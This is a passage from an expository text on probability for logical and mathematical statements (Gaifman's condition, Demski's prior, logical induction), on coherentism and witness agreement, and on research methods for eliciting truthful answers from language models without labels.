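After 999 passes, the law's probability is about 0.99. If the prior had given the law only 0.001, 99 passes would have raised it to just 0.09. Two learners with the same perfect record of checks can therefore give the law probabilities of 0 and 0.92. As in the no-free-lunch argument, we can't tell from the record which learner started from the better prior.

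### Gaifman's condition

A positive prior probability is necessary for learning a law, but it isn't always enough. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman studied how to assign probabilities to the sentences of a formal language, and he proposed a condition for universal sentences. Let φ(1), φ(2), φ(3) and so on be the instances of "every x satisfies φ", one for each object that the language can name. Gaifman's condition is

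P(every x satisfies φ) = the limit, as n grows, of P(φ(1) and φ(2) and … and φ(n)).

A universal law implies all of its instances, so it can never be more probable than the first n of them taken together. Gaifman's condition adds that it must not be less probable than the limit of that probability as n grows.

Both priors above satisfy the condition. Under the uniform prior, the probability of n passes falls towards 0, which is also the probability of the law. Under the other, both probabilities are 0.1 in the limit. A third prior does not satisfy the condition. It gives 0.1 to the law, 0.1 to the hypothesis that every object with a name passes while some nameless object fails, and 0.8 to the uniform part. The probability of n passes then falls towards 0.2, while the law's prior probability is 0.1. Checks can never raise the law's probability above 0.5, because every check fits the rival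 hypothesis equally well.

The axioms of arithmetic, in the form logicians usually use, cannot exclude the rival hypothesis even for whole numbers. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, describe a structure that contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus extra "non-standard" numbers that nobody could reach by counting up from 0. A property can hold for every ordinary number and fail for one of the extra ones, so the universal statement is false in this structure even though every instance that anyone can write down is true.

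Hutter and colleagues prove that passing checks raise a law's probability towards 1 exactly when two things hold: the law starts above zero, and Gaifman's condition holds for it. They then construct a prior that can learn a very wide range of laws. It uses only structures without hidden exceptions, meaning that whenever two functions differ, they differ for some object that the language can name. The construction has three steps:

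1. List every sentence that is true in at least one such structure.
2. For the sentence in position i on the list, choose one of these structures in which it is true, and give that structure a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and add up to 1.
3. Define the probability of any sentence as the total weight of the chosen structures in which it is true.

Every sentence on the list gets a positive probability, so if an axiom and its negation are both on it, the prior rules out neither. But the weights are arbitrary because they depend on the order of the list and on the structures chosen. The thousandth sentence is guaranteed a probability of about one in a million, whatever its content. No computer can carry out the first step, either, because no general procedure can determine which sentences belong on the list.

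However, Gaifman's condition gives some consistent statements a probability of zero. If a language has only one name, Anna, the condition makes "everyone is tall" exactly as probable as "Anna is tall". The statement "Anna is tall, but somebody isn't" then has a probability of zero, although it is consistent. Hutter and colleagues accept this, and require a positive probability only for the sentences on their list.

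In arithmetic, Gaifman's condition is too strong for any program to satisfy. Any true calculation with particular numbers has a proof, so its probability should be 1. The condition then requires a probability of 1 for every true law about such calculations and, by repeating the argument, for every true statement of arithmetic. Logicians have shown that no program can identify all these truths, even if it can keep revising its guesses forever.

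### Theories made of random sentences

*Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) defines a prior that a computer can at least approximate. Demski imagines a process that builds a theory by drawing random sentences one at a time. The process draws each symbol with a fixed probability set by a simple grammar, so short sentences come up more often than long ones. It keeps a new sentence if it is consistent with those already in the theory, discards it otherwise, and continues forever. The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the theory.

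The process never includes a contradiction, and it eventually includes every provable sentence, because a provable sentence can't conflict with the sentences already included. If A is an independent sentence, the process eventually includes either A or its negation, depending on the earlier draws. A general law can be one of the first sentences drawn, so its probability starts above zero.

Suppose each draw produces A with probability 0.002 and "not A" with probability 0.001, since the negation is longer, and no other sentence bears on A. The probability of A is then 0.002/0.003, or 2/3. If the language had used a basic symbol for the opposite idea instead, it could have been 1/3. In practice many other sentences imply A or its negation, which weakens this effect, but the result still depends partly on notation. The post *Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score* proposes another method, which is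 to choose the probabilities that score best if an adversary then decides what is true. For one independent sentence considered alone, this gives 1/2. The post nevertheless considers Demski's prior better overall. All these numbers are consistent with the axioms, so a proof can't decide between them.

### Why a search cannot rule out a hidden contradiction

To follow Demski's process exactly, a computer would have to know whether each new sentence contradicts the earlier ones. His approximation spends a limited time looking for a contradiction after each draw, and removes the latest sentence if it finds one. It stops when the theory contains A or "not A", records which, and starts again with a longer time limit. Every contradiction has a finite proof, so a long enough search will find it. As the limit grows, the approximation accepts inconsistent theories less and less often, and Demski proves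 that the share of runs whose theory contains A approaches the prior probability of A.

No program can calculate in advance, for every theory, how long to search for a contradiction before declaring the theory consistent. A program that could do so would be able to decide whether any given list of sentences is consistent, by searching for that long. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this. Some fairly short theories must therefore contain contradictions that take an enormously long proof to reach.

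Searching for a contradiction in a theory without finding one is evidence that the theory is consistent. Consistency is a universal law, that no proof of any length leads to a contradiction, and each length searched without finding one is another check the law has passed. Suppose a theory has a 10 percent chance of being inconsistent, and that half of all inconsistent theories like it would have produced a contradiction by now. The chance that it is inconsistent then falls to 0.05/0.95, or about 5 percent. If 99 percent of them would have produced one by now, it falls to about 0.1 percent. But someone has to estimate that share, and if the estimate is too high, the contradictions that would correct it are ones nobody has found yet.

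### Learning from how often similar statements are true

A reasoner with a good prior should also learn from statistics about mathematical statements. In notes on logical priors, Jeremy Hahn proposes a test: if a reasoner learns that 90 percent of the statements in some sequence are true, it should give each one a probability of about 0.9, unless logic implies otherwise. According to Hahn, past logical priors such as Demski's and Hutter's fail this test. A preference for short theories could make a reasoner too sure about which statements are false. For a sequence of 100 statements, "the first 90 are true and the last ten are false" is much shorter than a list of ten exceptions scattered at random.

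Demski and others later modified his prior. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a version that draws random computer programs instead of random sentences. The post *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* then pointed out that this version has a fairly large chance of drawing a program whose first prediction is about the sentence in question. Such a program has made no earlier predictions that could have shown it to be unreliable. A better method would give influence to programs that have already been useful.

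### Prices that no trader can exploit

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses betting to assign these probabilities. It starts from a flaw in ordinary probability theory, which requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, basic arithmetic implies that it is. A reasoner who obeyed the rule would therefore have to be as sure of that digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated anything. This makes the rule useless for someone still working out what the axioms imply.

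In this setting, the reasoner's probabilities are prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.7 means that anyone can buy or sell the share for 70 cents. Each day, a slow theorem-prover may add to its list of proved sentences, the reasoner sets new prices, and traders place their orders. A trader is a program that uses the history of prices to compute what to buy and sell. Its running time on day n must not exceed some fixed polynomial in n, such as n³.

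A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss counts as possible if it would occur under some assignment of true and false that fits everything the prover has shown so far. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day and make a sure profit of 50 cents on each once the prover had found the proof. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the prover shows that at least one of A and B is true, although neither has a proof. A trader who buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents pays $5 for shares worth at least $10. The two prices must eventually add up to about $1 or more, or a trader could keep doing this forever.

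Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that produces such prices. They require each trader's orders to change smoothly with the prices, which guarantees that at some prices the trader has no reason to trade. The algorithm combines the traders into one, adding more of them each day, and looks for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing. The resulting prices reflect patterns long before the prover confirms them. For example, if no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows.

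### What logical induction guarantees

If the prover's theory is consistent and the sentence A is independent of it, the price of A converges to a limit. If the price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limits for all sentences together form one probability distribution over the consistent ways of completing the theory.

The limit for A is strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues show this with a trader who starts with one dollar. The trader buys a share in A when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. If the price approached zero, the trader would accumulate an unlimited number of shares for less than a dollar in total. Because the prover never refutes A, every share could still pay $1. The trader would therefore exploit the market, so the price cannot approach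 zero. The same argument for "not A" shows that the price of A cannot approach $1.

The limit also stays away from both ends by an amount that depends on the complexity of A. Let κ(A) be roughly the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints A. Then there is a positive constant C, the same for every sentence, such that

C × 2^(−κ(A)) ≤ limiting probability of A ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ(A)).

Each additional 20 bits of complexity lowers the minimum probability by a factor of about a million. The theorem does not give a value for C, so the formula gives no usable estimate for any particular axiom.

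Some theories, including standard set theory (ZFC), need infinitely many axioms. If each axiom independently had a probability of one half, the probability that all of them are true would be zero. A logical inductor gives a positive probability to all the axioms on a list being true together, provided that the list is consistent and a program can generate it. If a new axiom A is proposed, conditioning all the inductor's probabilities on A produces a logical inductor for the old theory with A added.

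### What logical induction leaves open

These theorems guarantee that the probability of an independent axiom A does not converge to the right answer, since the limit stays below 1 if A is true and above 0 if A is false. They also do not ensure that the limit is on the right side of one half. For a complicated sentence, the bounds allow a limit of 0.01 as well as 0.99.

Logical inductors also fail Gaifman's condition. If the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent, they can neither prove nor refute the statement that they are. On day n, a logical inductor for arithmetic can assign a probability to the claim that no proof shorter than f(n) symbols leads to a contradiction, where f is any computable function, however fast it grows. This probability approaches 1 as n increases. But the probability that no proof of *any* length leads to a contradiction stays below 1 forever, because the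 prover never rules out non-standard numbers, and one of these could be the length of a "proof" of a contradiction that nobody could ever write down.

Any computable method would share this failure in some form. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Will Sawin and Demski, who showed that no program can even approximate probabilities that are open-minded about unproved sentences, satisfy Gaifman's condition and are coherent in a weak sense. Hutter's prior satisfies Gaifman's condition but isn't computable, whereas logical induction is computable but doesn't satisfy the condition. A real machine has to be computable, so it can't become certain of every true law. This limit may matter less than it seems, since most uses of a law depend on its next few instances, and a logical inductor can become nearly certain of those.

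Its guarantees about hidden contradictions have a similar limit. If an efficient program produces an endless series of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor learns to assign each new one a low probability of being consistent as it appears, often long before anyone could find the contradiction. For a single inconsistent theory, the theorem doesn't specify when that probability must become low. More generally, the guarantees apply in the long run and don't constrain the prices on any particular day. If every price were set to zero on the 23rd day, the sequence would still count as a logical inductor.

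The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and no program can calculate how long its probabilities take to become accurate. Its inventors present it as a theoretical ideal, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account, calls it only a "partial solution". *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to choosing actions. It describes agents that keep testing efficiently computable hypotheses about how to act and follow those that lead to the predicted rewards. This method too would fail to test an axiom that never affects a reward.

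An AI that reasoned like a logical inductor would never have to accept or reject the continuum hypothesis. It could give the hypothesis an intermediate probability and work out what follows in either case. If the hypothesis is independent of everything the system will ever prove, that probability depends on the system's built-in preference for simplicity and on how the hypothesis is connected to other sentences. Only the connections can be corrected, because a trader can profit when the prices of two sentences are inconsistent, even without knowing what either sentence means.

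## Testing premises against one another

A system can detect an inconsistency among its beliefs without looking up an answer, as a trader in a logical inductor does. If it believes that Anna is older than Ben, Ben is older than Carl and Carl is older than Anna, at least one of these beliefs is false. Most of the doubt usually falls on the premise that was least certain beforehand, as in Dorling's calculation about the Moon.

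Consistency proves much less. Suppose a system answers yes or no to each of 20 unrelated statements. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sets of answers, all of them consistent but only one entirely correct. Asking about each statement's negation as well adds a test, because the system should answer yes to one and no to the other. But about a million sets of answers still pass, including the one that is wrong about everything.

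Coherentists need more than consistency, and most also require beliefs to make one another more probable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, many of them claim that coherence is an indication of truth, without defining truth as coherence.

### The case for coherence

In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis described several witnesses, none of them very reliable, who independently tell the same detailed story. Their agreement can make the story very probable, even if each report alone is weak evidence and the story was improbable to begin with, because mistaken witnesses would be unlikely to arrive at the same details by chance.

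Reflective equilibrium is a related method, which Nelson Goodman described in 1955 for rules of reasoning and John Rawls named and applied to ethics in 1971. A person starts with general principles and judgements about particular cases. Where the two conflict, the person revises whichever they are less willing to keep, until no conflicts remain. Someone who thinks that promises are always binding, but would break a lunch appointment to save a drowning child, will probably revise the principle. Russell's regressive method used evident results to support less evident premises. In reflective equilibrium, a premise can also overturn a result, as when mathematicians kept the axiom of choice and gave up the intuition that every piece of a ball has a volume.

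Coherentists can argue that a learner has no alternative to testing beliefs against one another. Even checking a belief about the temperature by reading a thermometer relies on further beliefs about thermometers and eyesight. On this view, a learner can only try to make all its beliefs fit together.

### The witness calculation

To illustrate Lewis's point with numbers, suppose two witnesses report that a statement is true, and each is twice as likely to report this if it is true as if it is false. If the witnesses are conditionally independent, meaning that once the truth is fixed, knowing whether one erred doesn't help predict whether the other did, their likelihood ratios multiply to 2 × 2 = 4. A statement that started at 50 percent rises to 67 percent after one report and 80 percent after two. Ten such witnesses have a combined ratio of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which raises a statement's odds from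 1 to 100 to about 10 to 1.

Suppose each witness is just as likely to make the report whether or not it is true. Each ratio is then 1, and so is the product, however many witnesses agree. So under conditional independence, the philosopher Laurence BonJour was wrong to claim in 1985 that enough agreement between independent witnesses would support their story even if no single report had any credibility of its own.

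The coherentist's best reply is to question the independence. Suppose a crime has ten equally likely suspects, and two witnesses have either both decided to tell the truth (probability 0.1) or both decided to lie. If they lie, each picks one of the nine innocent suspects at random. One witness's accusation is then worthless. The probability of naming a particular suspect is 0.1 if that suspect is guilty, and 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1 if not. But if both name the same suspect, the calculation changes:

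- If the suspect is guilty, both name them with probability 0.1.
- If the suspect is innocent, both name them with probability 0.9 × 1/9 × 1/9 ≈ 0.011.

The likelihood ratio is 9, which raises the probability of guilt from 10 to 50 percent. Michael Huemer derived a general condition for results of this kind in 2007. The increase depends on the premise that the witnesses are either both honest or both lying, and that if they are lying, they choose their lies independently. If they had agreed on a lie or one had copied the other, the ratio would fall back to 1.

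Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, accepts that agreement needs individually credible witnesses, but denies that this refutes coherentism. Coherentists claim that no belief is *justified* by itself, which is compatible with each belief being somewhat more likely to arise if it is true. This seems right as a defence of coherentism, but it gives little help to a learner who has to decide whether its own beliefs are more likely to arise if they are true.

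The same calculation applies to projective determinacy. Set theorists first defended it by pointing to its consequences, and later derived it from an axiom about very large infinite numbers. The support for that axiom is like a second witness's testimony, and it counts in full only if it is evidence of truth on its own and doesn't come from the same preferences that made determinacy attractive.

### Why no measure of coherence tracks truth in every case

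Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that no measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent story is more probable, even when every witness has some credibility and other things are equal.

Three equally reliable witnesses each report a different claim. In story A, all three claims are true with probability 0.1, exactly one is false with probability 0.2, and all three are false with probability 0.7. In story B, all three are true with probability 0.1, and exactly two are false with probability 0.9. If each report has a likelihood ratio of L, every false claim makes the set of reports L times less probable. The probabilities that the whole story is true are therefore

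A: 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2/L + 0.7/L³)

B: 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/L²).

| Likelihood ratio of each report | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 31% |
| 10 | 83% | 92% |

Story A is more probable than story B when the witnesses are weak, but less probable when they are strong. A measure of coherence that depends only on the probabilities of the claims has to rank the stories the same way in both rows, so it is wrong in at least one of them.

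Erik Olsson reached a similar conclusion in *Against Coherence* (2005) for witnesses who say exactly the same thing. Suppose each of two witnesses either knows who committed a crime or guesses at random, and both name the same suspect. If each has a 20 percent chance of knowing, the probability that the suspect is guilty is 58 percent with ten suspects and 69 percent with two. If each has a 50 percent chance of knowing, the probabilities are 93 and 90 percent, so guilt is then more likely with ten suspects. No fixed ranking of the two agreements by coherence matches the order of these probabilities for both kinds of witness.

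Both results assume that the witnesses are independent and that coherence depends only on the claims, not on their sources. Bovens and Hartmann responded with a partial ranking. They call one set of claims more coherent than another only if it is more probable at every level of reliability, which leaves pairs like A and B unranked. A coherentist can also add beliefs about the sources' reliability to the system, since people do have such beliefs, but those beliefs would then need support too.

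A more useful reply, which Olsson himself developed with Stefan Schubert, is that coherence may be better evidence that the sources are reliable than that their claims are true. In the last example, if each witness has a 20 percent chance of knowing, the probability that both know starts at 4 percent. Agreement raises it to 29 percent with ten suspects but only to 8 percent with two. At any intermediate level of reliability, the increase is larger with ten suspects because the witnesses are less likely to agree by chance.

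### Contrast-consistent search

A language model can answer thousands of related questions, so researchers can test coherence on a much larger scale than with witnesses. Their aim is elicitation, which means getting a trained model to output what it represents as true. Unsupervised elicitation does this without giving the model any correct answers.

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced an early method of this kind, contrast-consistent search. For each statement, the researcher makes two versions of a prompt, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and records the model's activations for each. Subtracting the average activation of each group removes most of the difference due to the words "Yes" and "No" themselves. A probe then turns the two sets of activations into probabilities, p₊ that the "Yes" version is true and p₋ that the "No" version is. Training adjusts the probe to make this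 quantity small:

(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term penalises inconsistency, because the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second penalises indecision, since a probe that always gave 0.5 and 0.5 would be consistent but useless. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The minimum is zero, when one probability is 1 and the other is 0.

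Swapping p₊ and p₋ leaves the formula unchanged, so it can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. Researchers who test the method usually pick whichever reading fits the correct answers better, which requires knowing some answers. Properties other than truth can also separate the two versions. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues added a character's opinion to the prompts and found that the probe could detect agreement with the character instead of truth.

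### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, asked for more than consistency between pairs. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for a set of labels, such as "true" and "false", in which the model can predict each label from all the others. The score of a set of labels is

α × (sum of log P(label | its example and all the other labelled examples)) − (number of inconsistencies).

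The researchers get the probabilities from the model by putting the other labelled examples into its prompt. α sets the balance between the two parts. The rules for inconsistency are simple. For example, two different answers to the same arithmetic problem can't both be true.

Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm searches step by step:

1. Label a few examples at random, typically eight, and repair any inconsistencies.
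2. Pick another example, or return to an old one, and give it the label the model finds most probable in view of the rest.
3. Repair any inconsistency this creates, choosing the consistent pair of labels with the best score.
4. Keep the change if the total score improves. If it doesn't, keep it with a probability that is lower for larger losses and falls as the search goes on.

Accepting some losses early helps the search escape a poor start. In one test that started with eight labels, all of them wrong, final accuracy fell only moderately.

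Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the labels the search had found and compared them with models fine-tuned on correct or human labels. The tasks were judging solutions to school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca), and guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. The table gives accuracy in percent. For contrast-consistent search, it shows the result with the most favourable layer and reading.

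| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal Coherence Maximization | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct) |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct) |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (human) |
| Blog authors | not tested | 79.7 | 80.5 (correct) |

People guessed the blog authors correctly only about 60 percent of the time, so on this task the method recovered an ability that the model would have learned badly from human labels. The researchers also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model (a model that scores answers) built without human labels. Another of the company's reward models gave this assistant about the same average score as an assistant trained with human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and code.

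Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability matters most to these results. Removing logical consistency did only moderate harm on TruthfulQA, although on Alpaca the search then almost always ended up giving every example the same label. In one of their examples, consistency requires exactly one of the statements "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "lying is more harmless than honesty" to be true, and likewise for a second pair about writing correct code and cheating on its tests. Calling lying and cheating more harmless would satisfy both rules, but mutual predictability favors the opposite labels because of what the model learned in pretraining.

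The method therefore starts with witnesses that already have some credibility, as Lewis's argument requires. Its labels also worked better as examples in a prompt than equally accurate labels with random errors. The researchers suspect this is because the labels match the model's own understanding of the task, which would include any consistent mistakes in its training data.

To show the limits of the method, the researchers invented a private preference for poems that mention the sun. They generated pairs of poems in which only one did, and asked a model which was better without telling it about the preference. The method recovered the preferred poems no better than chance. Nothing in the poems or the task favoured the sun rule over other ideas of quality, even though labels that followed it would have been perfectly consistent and a model might well have learned to predict them from enough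 examples. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same difficulty with preferences, and more unlabelled poems would not remove it.

### Coherence as a preference for short descriptions

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of why such methods can work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under the model. The joint probability is the probability of the first answer, multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Internal Coherence Maximization uses a similar measure, in which each answer is predicted from all the others rather than only from the earlier ones.

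In the paper's example, 30 percent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody puts it on only one of them. 35 percent put mustard on burgers and 35 percent put ketchup on fries, but only 17.5 percent do both. Picking the most popular sauce for each food separately could give mustard and ketchup. Picking the most coherent pair gives mayonnaise for both, even though it isn't the most popular sauce for either food.

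A set of answers with probability 2⁻⁵⁰ takes about 50 bits to describe in a code designed for the model's probabilities, so maximising coherence means looking for the shortest description. This connects coherence with regularisation, the practice of penalising complicated hypotheses so that a learner doesn't merely memorise its data. Qiu and colleagues prove that if N randomly chosen answers have been checked, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy on all questions differs from the accuracy on the checked ones by at most

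√((2 × description length in bits + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N).

With 10,000 checked answers and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 7 percentage points for a description of 50 bits and 22 points for one of 500 bits. The bound is useless without checked answers, because N is in the denominator. A short description lets accuracy on known answers carry over to unknown ones, but it doesn't ensure that this accuracy is high.

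The same work includes a proof that, among penalties of this kind, the starting probabilities closest to the process that generates the correct answers maximise a lower limit on worst-case accuracy. The researchers argue that a pretrained model is the best available approximation of that process. They note that this doesn't show the method beats other forms of regularisation in practice, a comparison they had not made.

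The researchers respond to the objection that a conspiracy theory can also be coherent by arguing that it will have a low probability under a model trained on a vast amount of factual text. The true answer doesn't have to be the most probable one for every question, but together the true answers must do better than a typical set of answers from the model. Otherwise the method may settle on a coherent falsehood. The researchers add that conflict with new observations has usually exposed false ideologies. That is plausible, but new observations are outside evidence, which a system comparing only its existing premises doesn't have.

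In their experiments, repeatedly resampling a small model's answers to arithmetic problems, each time in view of its other answers, raised accuracy from 24.9 to 35.6 percent. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9 percent, so part of the gain was lost when the process ran too long. Identifying the best round required the correct answers. In another experiment, which the researchers describe as slightly cherry-picked, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific questions and four emotional ones. After many rounds it answered the scientific questions in the emotional style too, and described photosynthesis as a "sacred invitation". The answers had become more coherent in style, but that kind of coherence doesn't make an account of photosynthesis more accurate.

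### When the coherent answer is to another question

In ordinary tests of these methods, truth is often the most noticeable difference between the examples. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder datasets that lack this advantage and two others. They tested both prompting and probes on pretrained Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion weights. One prompting method, bootstrapping, feeds the model's own labels back to it as examples over several rounds. In earlier work, it was about as accurate as Internal Coherence Maximization and used much less computation. The probes included contrast-consistent search and a simpler method, principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the "Yes" and "No" activations differ most.

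The researchers also tested easy-to-hard generalisation, in which a probe learns from an easy task with known answers and must then work on a harder one. The easy task was to judge statements about which of two numbers is larger. For comparison, they trained some methods on the correct answers to the hard task.

#### Features more noticeable than truth

For each arithmetic problem, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution. The researchers gave one of the two, chosen at random, a distinguishing feature. When the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with that solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation changed most results by less than 5 points, and a different grammatical tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion lowers accuracy more because it is more salient to the model.

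The methods failed more clearly on a dataset of political statements, each with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. All the methods found political leaning when the prompt asked about it, but nearly all still produced labels that matched political leaning better when the prompt asked about factual correctness. The exceptions were combinations of many probes found by principal component analysis. Similarly, for online comments, most methods' labels matched toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness.

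The labels in these cases may be coherent. A system that sorts statements into left-wing and right-wing has found a real pattern, and each label helps to predict the others. But this is not the pattern the system was meant to find, and further checks of the labels against one another would not reveal the mistake.

#### Training examples that are nearly all alike

Many important uses involve looking for rare cases, such as malicious code among mostly harmless code. Contrast-consistent search may struggle with these because it subtracts the average of the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for the "No" versions. If every claim in the training data is correct, every "Yes" version is true and every "No" version is false, so the subtraction should also remove the difference between true and false.

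Both contrast-consistent search and principal component analysis did become much worse at arithmetic when all the training solutions were correct. But they did as well as before, or better, when all the solutions were incorrect, even though the same reasoning applies to that case. So the explanation is at best incomplete.

For code, the models had to recognise sequences of ten commands that downloaded and ran malicious software. The researchers scored each method by the probability that it would correctly rank a random pair of one safe and one malicious sequence. Guessing scores 0.5. When 99 or 100 percent of the training sequences were safe, no method that used them scored above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which did not use them, scored 0.87 on the larger model. It scored only 0.67 on the smaller model, where contrast-consistent search could reach 0.75 with balanced data.

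#### Questions without a definite answer

An ideal method would be confident about arithmetic and uncertain about political value judgements, such as the claim that the right to bear arms should be a basic liberty. The researchers asked the larger model to judge a mix of arithmetic solutions and political value judgements, then measured how much of the variation in the scores came from differences among the arithmetic solutions. This share would be close to 100 percent if the political statements all received the same middling score, and 50 percent if both groups received the same range of scores.

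Some methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones more than 80 percent of the time, but none reached 60 percent on the measure of confidence. Their verdicts on value judgements were nearly as definite as their verdicts on arithmetic. Contrast-consistent search partly separated the examples by dataset, though the researchers admit that the difference between the datasets was unrealistically large.

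#### Two partial remedies

Canavan and colleagues hoped combining methods would help. They took a vote among 128 or 256 different probes, in case the most noticeable feature was wrong but others tracked the truth. They also added easy questions with known answers, either by training a probe on both kinds of data at once or by giving more influence to probes that did well on the easy task. These changes helped in some cases, including the political statements, but no combination was reliable across all the challenges.

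The researchers tested models from 2024, which had to judge each statement without reasoning first, and didn't test fine-tuning, which Wen and colleagues had used for their best results. Larger or newer models might do better, but a user without correct answers couldn't tell whether they had. The researchers call this the danger of silent failure, since people most need unsupervised methods where nobody can check whether they work.

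### Neighbouring facts

Another proposal is to test a belief against others on the same subject. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other speakers agreeing on a wrong name, accuracy fell to 33.8 percent. The model's consistency was therefore a poor sign that it would stick to its answers.

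The researchers then used another language model to generate related questions for each of 2,000 facts. About eight questions per fact remained after automatic checks and a review by human experts. For a fact about a mathematician, the questions might cover the person's nationality, career or dates. The researchers' score, Neighbor-Consistency Belief, is how often the tested model answers the main question correctly, multiplied by the geometric mean of how often it answers each related question correctly. If the model always answers the main question correctly and answers two related questions correctly 90 and 40 percent of the time, the score is 1 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

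Models were less likely to abandon correct answers about facts with high scores. Among answers that four models had initially given with complete consistency, the researchers compared the top 35 percent by score with the bottom 35 percent. Under pressure from other speakers, one model's accuracy fell by 16.0 percent in the high group and 25.7 percent in the low group. For a model trained to reason before answering, the drops were 11.3 and 22.6 percent. The gap didn't shrink consistently in larger models of the same family.

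This is a better test of whether a model will keep a correct answer, but it doesn't establish which answers are correct. Scoring requires already knowing the correct answers to the related questions, and the comparison included only facts the model already had right. Measuring how well the model's answers fit together would remove the need for an answer key, but a model that had confused Newton with Leibniz could then score highly by answering every related question as if it were about Leibniz.

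Xu and colleagues used the same idea in training. They taught a model 100 facts it hadn't known, and trained it to give the same answers no matter what text, related or irrelevant, came before the question. Its average accuracy under pressure was 60.6 percent, compared with 33.4 percent for the better of two ordinary training methods. The procedure would work just as well on a false statement, and the researchers warn that it could make a model's errors harder to correct.

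## Estimating which sources are reliable

The witness calculation took each witness's reliability as given, but in practice a reader has to estimate it. A reader who can't look up the answers can't count how often each source was right. But if several sources answer the same questions, the pattern of their agreements can be enough to estimate each one's accuracy.

### Accuracy without an answer key

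Suppose three reference works, A, B and C, answer the same long list of yes-or-no questions. A is right 90 percent of the time, B 80 percent and C 70 percent. Given the true answer, their errors are independent, and each work is as likely to err when the true answer is yes as when it is no. A reader sees only the works' answers and doesn't know any of these percentages.

For each pair of sources, the reader can calculate an agreement score, which is the share of questions on which the two agree minus the share on which they disagree. A and B are both right on 72 percent of the questions (0.9 × 0.8) and both wrong on 2 percent (0.1 × 0.2), so they agree on 74 percent and disagree on 26 percent, for a score of 0.48.

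There is a quicker way to get the same number. For each source, let a = 2 × accuracy − 1, which is how often it is right minus how often it is wrong. This gives 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. The expected score of two independent sources is the product of their values of a:

- A and B: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- A and C: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32
- B and C: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

The reader can now work backwards. Multiplying the two scores that involve A and dividing by the remaining one cancels out B and C:

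a² for source A = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

So a is 0.8, and the reader has correctly worked out that A's accuracy is 0.9 without looking up any answers. The same calculation gives accuracies of 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C. The method needs at least three sources, because two sources provide only one score for two unknown accuracies.

The method also needs many questions. With 100 questions, each score is typically off by about 0.1. If the score for B and C came out at 0.14 instead of 0.24, a² for A would be 1.10, which would put A's accuracy above 100 percent. With 10,000 questions, the typical error is 0.01, and an error of that size in the same score would still put the estimate of A's accuracy between 89 and 91 percent.

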